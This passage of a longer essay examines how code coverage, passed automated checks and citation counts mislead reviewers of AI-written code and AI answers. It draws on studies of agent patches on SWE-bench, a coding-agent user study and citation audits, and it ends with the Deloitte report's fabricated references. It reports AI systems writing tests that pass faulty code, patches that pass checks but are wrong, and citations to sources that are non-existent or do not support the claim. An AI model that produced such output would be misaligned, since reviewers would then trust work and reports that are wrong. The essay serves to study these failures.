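Whether coverage is informative therefore depends on whether the existing code is correct, which coverage doesn't measure. A test that records the code's present behaviour will help to catch mistakes in later changes if the code is right, but it may help to preserve a mistake that is already there. Mutation scores don't solve this problem. Mutation tools require tests that pass on the existing program, so they would have to exclude any test that fails because of a real bug.

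### Faults that tests trigger but do not detect

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models write both the code and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 solutions to Python programming tasks, some from the original instructions and some from versions that Larbi and colleagues had previously made ambiguous or incomplete. The researchers compared each solution with a reference solution that they assumed was correct, and found that 73,785 behaved differently from it on at least one test.

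Most of these faults were easy to trigger. About 16% of them changed the result of more than 99% of the tests. The researchers removed every fault that at least a quarter of the tests triggered, which left 30,513. They then kept only the fault that was hardest to trigger for each task and model, which left 6,066.

A model then wrote tests for the faulty programs. The researchers built suites by picking from these tests at random and keeping each one that increased statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score, until the suite matched the score of all the tests together. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and each measure. On average, suites chosen by statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen by branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen by mutation score 32.2%. All three kinds of suite detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults.

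The difference between triggering and detection comes from the oracle. For programs by GPT-5-mini on the largest set of tasks, the suites chosen by branch coverage triggered 81% of the faults but detected 0.7%. For most faults, then, the tests contained an input that made the program go wrong, but no assertion that failed as a result. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to models taking the expected output from the code instead of from the task. The purchasing manager's checklist had a similar weakness, because the ticks and the total relied on the same misreading of the price list.

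The researchers deliberately kept the hardest faults and removed others, many of which even a careless suite would trigger, so the 1% to 2% does not estimate how many ordinary faults such tests would find. This selection makes the triggering rate low by design. It less directly explains why the tests detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered, because the researchers ranked faults by how hard they were to trigger, not by how hard the wrong output was to recognise. Some of the instructions were also incomplete, and a model cannot write assertions for requirements it was not given.

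If the faulty code misleads the models, hiding it should help. The researchers took the inputs that triggered faults and asked models to write new assertions from the task description alone. In suites chosen by mutation score, the detection rate rose by six to seven percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. In suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, it did not change. The researchers say they expected this because they had changed only the assertions, not the inputs. That explains why coverage stayed the same, but better assertions should still have detected more faults. The benefit of hiding the code is therefore uncertain, and even the best result left more than 70% of the faults undetected.

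The suites chosen by coverage also had little advantage over random ones, whereas Chen and colleagues had found a clear advantage with developer-written tests. The five models in this study were mostly small and cheap, and stronger ones may narrow the difference because they may be better at inferring what faulty code was meant to do. For now, an overseer should be less reassured by high coverage when a model wrote the tests by reading unverified code than by the same coverage when the tests were based on the requirements.

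### How organisations use coverage

Programmers have long disagreed about how to use coverage. Ivanković (2014) described three groups at Google when a team began promoting coverage within the company. The first wanted to enforce a minimum percentage on all code. The second used coverage to find code that needed more tests, but did not assume that code was well tested just because the tests had run it. The third considered the measure harmful because it gave a false sense of security.

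Some industries enforce a minimum level of coverage. The aviation standard DO-178B requires developers of the most critical aircraft software to satisfy modified condition/decision coverage, which examines the separate conditions within each decision. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that this requirement might add cost without improving quality, because a similar criterion predicted how many mutants a test suite would kill no better than statement coverage did. But their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found benefits only at that level, so their result is weak evidence against a rule that demands 100%.

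*Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) reports that individual teams at Google can require coverage but that the company sets no overall minimum. According to the newsletter The Coder Cafe, Google considers 60% acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary, and many teams use a tool that warns about a large drop in coverage without blocking the change. A threshold that blocks changes would give programmers a reason to write whatever tests raise coverage with the least effort. The delivery test with no assertions would satisfy any threshold for the function it runs, though none of these studies counted how often programmers write such tests to meet a threshold.

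At Google, a colleague normally reviews each code change before it joins the company's codebase. The review tool shows coverage as a percentage for each file and for the whole change, and colours line numbers green if tests run the line and orange if they don't. Most developers see coverage because the company's tools display it. In 2018, only about 0.5% of developers ran the coverage command themselves on an average day, and about 30% did so at least once in the year.

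A reviewer can learn more from the colours than from the percentage. An orange line is certainly untested by that suite, but a green line may lack a useful assertion. In Google's advice on coverage, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) write that "What's not covered is more meaningful than what is covered", and recommend discussing particular untested lines during review instead of focusing on an arbitrary target. They add that some lines, such as those that only log debugging information, matter much less than others.

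*Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Google tool that tries to pick out the gaps that matter. It highlights untested lines that resemble code that programmers have tested elsewhere or code that runs often in live use. Developers mostly liked it, and it raised coverage more than the ordinary coverage colours did. It helps reviewers find missing tests, but it does not examine the assertions in existing tests.

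### What coverage does to reviewers

Surveys show that developers value coverage, but not how they interpret it. The 2019 Google study surveyed 3,000 of the company's developers and received 512 replies (17%), so people who care about coverage may be overrepresented. According to a secondhand summary by BestHub, 45% said they often used coverage when writing a change and 40% when reviewing one. A reviewer who often uses coverage could be looking for gaps or taking reassurance from a high number, and these figures do not distinguish the two. They also leave out managers who see only a project's overall percentage.

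The strongest evidence about reviewers comes from a three-month experiment that Google ran in 2019 and reported in *Productive Coverage*. The review tool hid coverage for 29,149 randomly chosen changes and showed it as usual for 28,557 others. Developers who tried to open the detailed coverage records for a change with hidden coverage saw a notice about the experiment and could turn coverage back on. This happened for 1,005 changes, and developers turned coverage back on for 607 of them. The main comparison between the two groups used only the changes for which nobody tried to open those records, about 95% of the total.

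Hiding coverage made reviews slower. Reviewers spent a median of 658 seconds actively working on a code change without coverage and 584 seconds, or 11% less, with it. Code authors also took slightly longer to respond to reviewers when coverage was hidden. But hiding it did not significantly affect how much coverage rose during the review. The median change in coverage was zero in both groups, perhaps because the median code change already had more than 90% coverage when the review began. Google's developers had also used the display for about a decade, so they may have kept the habits they learned from it even when it was hidden.

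Ivanković and colleagues had expected coverage to save time, because without it a reviewer must search the test files to find out whether a line has a test. If this is the whole explanation, reviewers learned the same thing faster and lost nothing. But a reviewer who saw a column of green numbers might also have finished sooner by skipping the assertions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measured time and coverage but not how many faults the reviewers missed.

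No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of coverage figures on whether reviewers judge code correctly. A suitable experiment would show reviewers the same changes, some of them faulty, with a high coverage figure, a low one, or none, and count how many faulty changes they approved. It would also need to record whether reviewers opened the tests, to distinguish an effect on how much they checked from an effect on how they judged the code.

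## Passed checks and the review of AI-written code

When a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a program, automated checks, mostly tests, usually run on it before a colleague reviews it. If they all pass, the reviewer sees a green mark and a message such as "all checks passed". Unlike a coverage percentage, this result depends on what the tests assert, but "all" refers only to the checks that ran, not to everything the program should do. The faulty delivery function, for example, passed every test that didn't try an order of exactly $50.

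Passed tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give three reasons. An agent that keeps working until its tests pass may not have done what the task requires. It may have built the same misreading into both the code and the tests. And even when its code is right, it tests only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change could break the rest unnoticed. Sion and April examined the last problem by planting 46 faults in three small services. A second agent that did not share the first one's reasoning or tests caught more of the faults than the first agent's own tests did. Using a model from a different company as the second agent did not improve the result further.

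### How often passing code is wrong

Many wrong changes also pass tests that people wrote and the agent never saw. Researchers have measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, or change to the code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, which come from the change that originally fixed the problem.

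In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stricter tests for the same problems. The model first wrote a varied set of tests, then added more for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run. Next it wrote "mutants", versions of the correct fix that contained a subtle mistake but still passed the original tests. When a mutant also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to reject it. Yu and colleagues ran the stricter tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

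In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed that would have failed on a password stored as a number. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. The first set of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251.

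Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, found a larger gap with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its patches passed the original tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, an AI auditor searched for a new test that the patch failed and the original fix passed. After the audit, 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues give this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

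Some of those 134 patches may be correct, because a patch can differ from the original fix on a detail that the problem description did not specify. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests required such details in 53 tasks, and they corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks would have reduced the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of those that had passed.

The counts give a rough likelihood ratio for a pass, assuming that patches were right if they passed both sets of tests and wrong otherwise.

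| | Top 30 agents | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches graded | 15,000 | 500 |
| Failed the original tests | 3,959 | 75 |
| Passed, but failed the stricter tests | 2,184 | 134 |
| Passed both | 8,857 | 291 |
| Share of wrong patches that passed the original tests | 36% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.8 | 1.6 |

A pass should raise the probability that a patch is right from 59% to 80% for the top 30 agents, but only from 58% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two studies looked for errors in different ways, which may explain the difference. The difference could also arise if newer models make fewer of the mistakes that ordinary tests catch, because their remaining mistakes would then be mostly ones that tests miss.

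Ma and colleagues also tried replacing tests with proof. For each task, they wrote a formal specification, which states mathematically what the code must do, and used software that can prove that code meets it for every permitted input. When the agent received a correct specification, its patches passed the hidden tests on about 95% of tasks, and also requiring a proof lowered that rate by less than one percentage point. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only some of the behaviour the task required. Code can therefore have a valid proof and still be wrong in behaviour that its specification doesn't cover.

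### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test is not conclusive either, because tests written for one particular fix may check for details that nobody asked for. OpenAI explains that these tests exist to validate that specific change, and so can be too strict as a general standard. In one Django task, the only stated requirement is that a date field should not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that stops the crash but returns something else fails.

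Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's tests. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%), and for 35% of the public tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A language model then loosened the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, and 1,331 of the 2,186 patches that had failed (61%) passed. Some of these patches may still have been wrong, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and the ones they inspected were mostly incomplete fixes.

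Their patches also came from the benchmark's top 30 entries. If these were the same 30 agents as in the table, and all 1,331 patches were correct, the likelihood ratio of a pass for those agents would fall from 2.8 to about 1.9. Reviewers who discard every failing change would also discard some good ones.

### The "Looks Fine to Me" experiment

These figures describe the code, not what people do when they see that it has passed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Six participants rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. In each task, the agent wrote one function for a fictitious fitness business, and the participant could read the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the function,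 they had to run hidden checks on it and get a pass. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently defective for another and visibly defective for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Silently defective code passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements. Visibly defective code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

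Two of the 216 tasks had no usable result. Of the rest, 71 had a silent defect, and participants fixed it in 28 (39%). Success varied greatly by task. One function was meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Only one of 12 participants fixed this boundary error, which resembles the one in the delivery function. Another function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill, and nine of 12 fixed that.

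Participants' confidence was a weak indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 3.49 for missed defects and 4.14 for fixed ones. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

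Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include the time spent correcting the code, so the difference does not show that a longer review would have found more defects.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the second group had only six people. (Together the two groups fixed 13 of 35, although the paper elsewhere gives 40% for silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14.) Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 14 of 36 (39%). The 50% straight after a failure is not clearly better, so the 1 in 11 is the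 result that most needs explaining. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that one success was enough to restore trust in the agent, but those six people may have been worse at finding defects.

### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues also went through the messages, test runs and edits in all 71 tasks to find where each review stopped.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
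| Did only general checking | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

General checking included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without naming a requirement. In the billing task, neither the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would reveal the missing refunds. To find the defect by testing, a participant had to think to test a charge with an equal refund, and then notice that the total was not zero. In five tasks, participants had such evidence on the screen and did not see what it meant. Reading the code could also reveal the defect, but few participants found it that way.

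In 37 of the 43 cases where a participant missed a defect, they had done some checking of their own. About 91% of participants again went beyond the required checks in the second round, but they checked more effectively. The share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, and the share who fixed it rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Seeing their results between rounds probably also helped, because many learned from them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant reported suspecting a trap in the questions after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Average confidence on these tasks still hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

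### Whether the passing check misled them

The experiment does not show how much the passing check contributed to these misses, because no group reviewed the same defective code without it. Participants might have missed as many defects, with as much confidence, even without the check, because the code looked plausible. The visibly defective tasks cannot serve as that comparison, because their failed checks came with an explanation of the defect and participants could not continue until the code passed.

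Some participants described relying on the check results. One ran some test cases and the required checks, and said that when both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But the check was the sole evidence in only six of the 71 tasks. It may have indirectly influenced the 23 reviews that stayed general by making a quick second look seem sufficient. Another participant said they put in limited effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

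The warning about the limits of the checks did not prevent 43 misses, much as reminders to verify had little effect in Skitka's flight simulator study. It may have prevented others, but every participant received it, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Participants may have understood that a pass was not proof of correctness but not known what else to test. That would be more a failure of checking than of surrogation, and it fits the finding that better programmers caught more defects.

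Because every function needed a pass before it was handed in, the pass couldn't help the recipient judge whether the function was correct. Right and wrong functions all had one, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. Many companies have the same rule for changes to their software. The rule keeps out code that fails the tests, but reviewers can't then use a pass to tell which of the finished changes are correct.

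### How reviewers treat AI-written changes at work

Reviewers say that passing automated checks is often not enough for them to accept AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). Respondents said how likely they were to accept, without requesting more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For simple tidying, 86.2% were likely to accept a person's change and 73.6% an AI system's. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. For security-sensitive code, few were likely to accept a change from either (8.4% and 5.4%).

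The question about AI always came second and referred to additional human explanation, so the true effect of authorship is probably smaller than these gaps. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports another survey, in which 64.9% of reviewers rated their initial trust in AI-written pull requests below their trust in human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues also found that 66.5% of reviewers wanted an AI-written change to pass its checks before they would start reviewing it. This requirement is reasonable, since a failed check is stronger evidence of a fault than a passed check is of correctness.

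Reviewers can also be strict in practice when they have the time and a reason to be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, but not whether a person or an AI system had written them. They would have refused about half of the 265 AI-written patches, for reasons that ranged from poor style to failing to solve the problem. METR adjusted this figure because the maintainers also refused 32% of the human-written patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers knew the code well, and METR paid them a bonus for good reviews. The models had only one attempt at each problem and dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

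Records of everyday work show much less scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. These figures do not measure how closely people looked, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may also approve without comment.

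According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else, possibly because many were for easy tasks.

The volume of work is a better explanation for the decline at the company than greater trust in passing code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely than the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That counts against a sudden drop in quality, but a silent defect leads to a reversal only after somebody notices it.

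*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that security-related AI-written pull requests with longer automated check runs were more likely to be accepted (odds ratio 1.19), perhaps because reviewers trust a change that has passed more tests. Longer runs may also be a sign of a larger project with different habits. Pull requests that included their own tests were less likely to be accepted (odds ratio 0.51), perhaps because reviewers put little faith in tests that came from the same source as the code.

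## Citations in AI answers and reports

AI search engines answer questions in prose, with numbered links to the web pages they cite. Deep research tools make dozens of searches, then write a long report with references. A reader can see at a glance how many citations an answer has, but must open the cited pages to find out what they contain.

A citation count does not distinguish between four properties: whether a sentence has a reference, whether the reference leads to a real document, whether that document is about the same subject as the sentence, and whether it contains what the sentence claims.

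Suppose the purchasing manager asks an AI search engine how reliable one supplier's machines are. It answers that they run for an average of 8,000 hours before their first repair, and it cites five sources.

| Source cited | Exists? | Relevant? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university test that nobody ever carried out | No | No | No |
| The supplier's page about its new head office | Yes | No | No |
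| A brochure that calls the machines reliable but gives no figure | Yes | Yes | No |
| A magazine test with an average of 5,000 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| A survey of owners with an average of 8,000 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five references are present, but only four of the sources exist, three are relevant and one supports the claim. One good source may be all the manager needs, but the manager can't tell from the count which one it is, or that the magazine test contradicts it. Even the supported claim may be wrong, since the owners may have misremembered, and a true claim can have five useless references.

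Software can count references and test whether links open. A quick look at a cited page is usually enough to judge whether it is relevant. What matters most to the manager is whether the page supports the claim, and this takes the most effort to check because it can require careful reading.

### How often sources support the claim

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early audit in which people checked answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat. About three-quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations.

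Newer tools search far more, but their citations are not clearly better. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Their software paired each sentence in a report with its citation and tried to download the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for six of the models.

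| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked on a few of GPT-5.4's citations to check them would have found that every link worked and nearly every page was on the right subject. But only about half of those pages supported the claim. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

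Part of the gap may come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, although it may have belonged only to the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Both choices lower the support rate. The judge can be wrong in either direction, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated it on only 50 to 100 human-reviewed judgments.

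They also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, mainly to search the web. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts when they had to combine more material. A report based on 150 searches would look better researched than one based on two, but its citations would be less reliable.

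Nobody has checked whether every citation these tools produce supports its claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes an audit that put 11,200 questions to each of ten AI search models and collected almost 1.3 million claim-citation pairs. The auditors followed websites' rules on automated access and could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. After removing other unusable cases, they could evaluate about 60% of the pairs. A page the auditors' software could not download may open normally for a human reader, so a failed download is poor evidence that a source does not exist.

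*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), a more recent study, examined AI systems' claims that earlier research had already addressed a question. Six systems were given the same set of papers. When they described a paper as a near match for the question, independent checks rejected the description in 26 of 38 cases (68%). The sample was small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 100%. The papers all existed, so the systems' mistake was to overstate what was in them.

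Three of the systems wrongly described 18% to 24% of one group of more loosely related papers as near matches. These errors made up a larger share of all near-match claims when truly close papers were scarce, so someone with a truly new question would get the least reliable citations. Suppose a system correctly identifies every close paper but also calls 20 of 100 loosely related papers near matches. If there are 20 close papers, half of its 40 near-match claims are wrong, but if there are only five, 80% of its 25 claims are wrong.

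### Weak evidence or none

These support rates limit what a reader can infer from a citation, because even with the best model in the table, nearly a quarter of the citations did not support their claim. The rates don't give a likelihood ratio, since the researchers did not compare citations on correct and incorrect sentences.

As with the fully ticked reports in the opening example, the presence of citations can reveal little about whether an answer is correct, because almost every answer has them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports on 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. Only 252 (9%) had no citations, and answers with citations in the text had nine on average. In *Verified Misguidance*, 7% of answers had no citations. The absence of citations could still be a strong warning sign.

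*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses medical questions and scoring criteria written by physicians to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, and accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the text. The presence of citations was therefore probably little evidence that these answers were correct (a likelihood ratio close to 1). One possible reason is that the model relies mostly on what it learned in training. Another is that it writes the answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it.

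The scoring criteria were designed for slightly longer answers, and longer overviews tended to score a little higher, so some scores may reflect what an overview left out rather than whether it was right. The result also covers only one product and one subject. In a system that answers only from retrieved documents, a missing citation might be more informative.

Nine citations are not necessarily better than two. If each of five citations on a sentence had an independent 48% chance of supporting it, at least one would do so 96% of the time, but the chances are not independent. If a model has misread a figure, all five citations may fail together, like the eight ticks on the purchasing report. Onweller and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models, which produced the most citations, had lower support rates than Anthropic's. The comparison covers too few companies to establish that citing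 more makes a model less accurate, but it gives no reason to treat a high count as a good sign.

A citation count alone is therefore very weak evidence that an AI answer is correct, and in some settings it may be no evidence at all. But unlike a tick, a citation tells the reader where to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with clickable sources. Whether citations help may depend on how often people use them.

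### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences.

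The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one citation or five citations on every answer. Among those who saw citations, some got the top web search results for the answer's text, and the others got addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions. The researchers called the search results "valid" citations, but nobody confirmed that they supported the answers, so the experiment varied relevance rather than support. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants could see the address by hovering over a number.

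| Citations shown | Average trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation and five citations each raised these readers' trust significantly compared with none, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust did not differ significantly between one and five citations.

Ding and colleagues report that the increase in trust held even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which left random citations 0.13 points above no citations. They did not report a test of this difference, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that it could easily be chance. The regression also treated the ratings as independent,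 although each person gave about ten, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

It is also unclear why random citations would lower trust at all. They looked exactly like relevant ones until someone moved the mouse over them, which participants did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (10%). The few answers with random citations that participants checked still averaged 7.55, so they can explain only a small part of the 0.27-point difference. Participants also did not trust later answers less after checking a random citation. The difference may partly reflect who happened to be in each group.

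Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This does not show that checking lowered their trust, because they chose which answers to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. Participants with five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96 with one citation), perhaps because the mouse had more citation numbers to pass over. Those who checked saw only an address unless they opened the page. The experiment also did not record whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether citations led people to trust wrong answers in particular.

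*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides more direct evidence on faulty citations. In an experiment on a large sample representative of the US population, people trusted AI search results less than traditional ones on average. Reference links significantly increased their trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented. Because the experiment was randomised and preregistered, it supports the claim about bad citations better than the regression by Ding and colleagues does.

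### User votes in Search Arena

Both experiments asked people about trust. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues instead examined which answers people preferred when asking questions for their own purposes. On a public website, users received two answers from anonymous AI search models and could vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes.

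The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another from the differences between them. The coefficient for the number of citations was positive (0.209), meaning that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a lead of one unit on the researchers' scale would raise the chance of winning for the answer with more citations from 50% to about 55%.

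The researchers then had a language model judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The paper calls citations that did neither irrelevant, though some of these pages covered a related subject without containing the claim, like the brochure in the purchasing example. Users rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

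The votes do not show that citations caused the preference. Users also favoured longer answers (0.334), which have room for more citations and more useful content. A model that searches more widely may write a better answer and also cite more irrelevant pages. Users voted for the answer they liked better, which may not be the one they considered more accurate.

Another comparison suggests that search can help even without visible citations. The researchers compared a model with and without web search, hiding the citations "to avoid vote bias". Overall, users preferred the two about equally, with 156 votes for the version without search, 143 for the version with it and 245 ties. But on questions that asked for a fact, they preferred the version with search. Users therefore probably like AI search answers partly for their text. Testing whether citations explain the rest of their preference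 would require showing the same answers with different citations, as Li and Aral did for trust.

### The Deloitte report

Professional reviewers can also accept references without noticing that the sources do not exist. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to independently review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits, and advise whether it worked as intended. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, had 141 footnotes.

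Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabrications attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The journalist Paul Karp first reported the problem in the Australian Financial Review. On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which she had confirmed did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. The journalist also asked about an article by Terry Carney, which was real, but the report had its title wrong and, according to the journalist, used it to justify a recommendation that its arguments went against.

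Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the department forwarded a second enquiry, which pointed out that the report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

On 2 September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter that DEWR later released, a deputy secretary objected that nobody had told her department, which had agreed only to the use of AI to analyse computer code. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September. In October, Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte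 would refund part of its fee, and that the new version left out more than a dozen references and footnotes to works that did not exist.

Using AI to complete citations is risky because a reviewer can see that a reference has no year or page number, but not that a model has guessed one. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), researchers had three models write reference entries for scientific papers. With web search, the models got 84% of the details right, but 65% for recent papers, even though they searched for almost all of those papers.

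Deloitte's first corrections also raise doubts about how the report used its sources. The report had cited one of the invented Crawford books in six places, each time with precise page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six references with a single real book chapter and gave no page numbers. The chapter may well be relevant to all six passages, but Deloitte apparently chose it after writing them.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, but PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes Rudge as saying that nobody could trust recommendations based on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". The invented references undermine any legal argument that depended on them. They are weaker evidence against findings based on interviews, internal documents or computer code. A reader would have to check those findings separately.

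### What the department checked

Emails that DEWR released show that staff looked at the references before Deloitte finished the report. On 1 July, an assistant director sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", which included broken links in 11 footnotes. Three led to a "page not found" error, and the rest had a stray space in the address.

Testing links could not have exposed the invented references in the first enquiry, because they had no links. When staff later checked every reference, they marked the sources behind all 11 broken links as accurate. The most visible defect in this report was therefore in references to real documents, while the invented books and article looked tidy.

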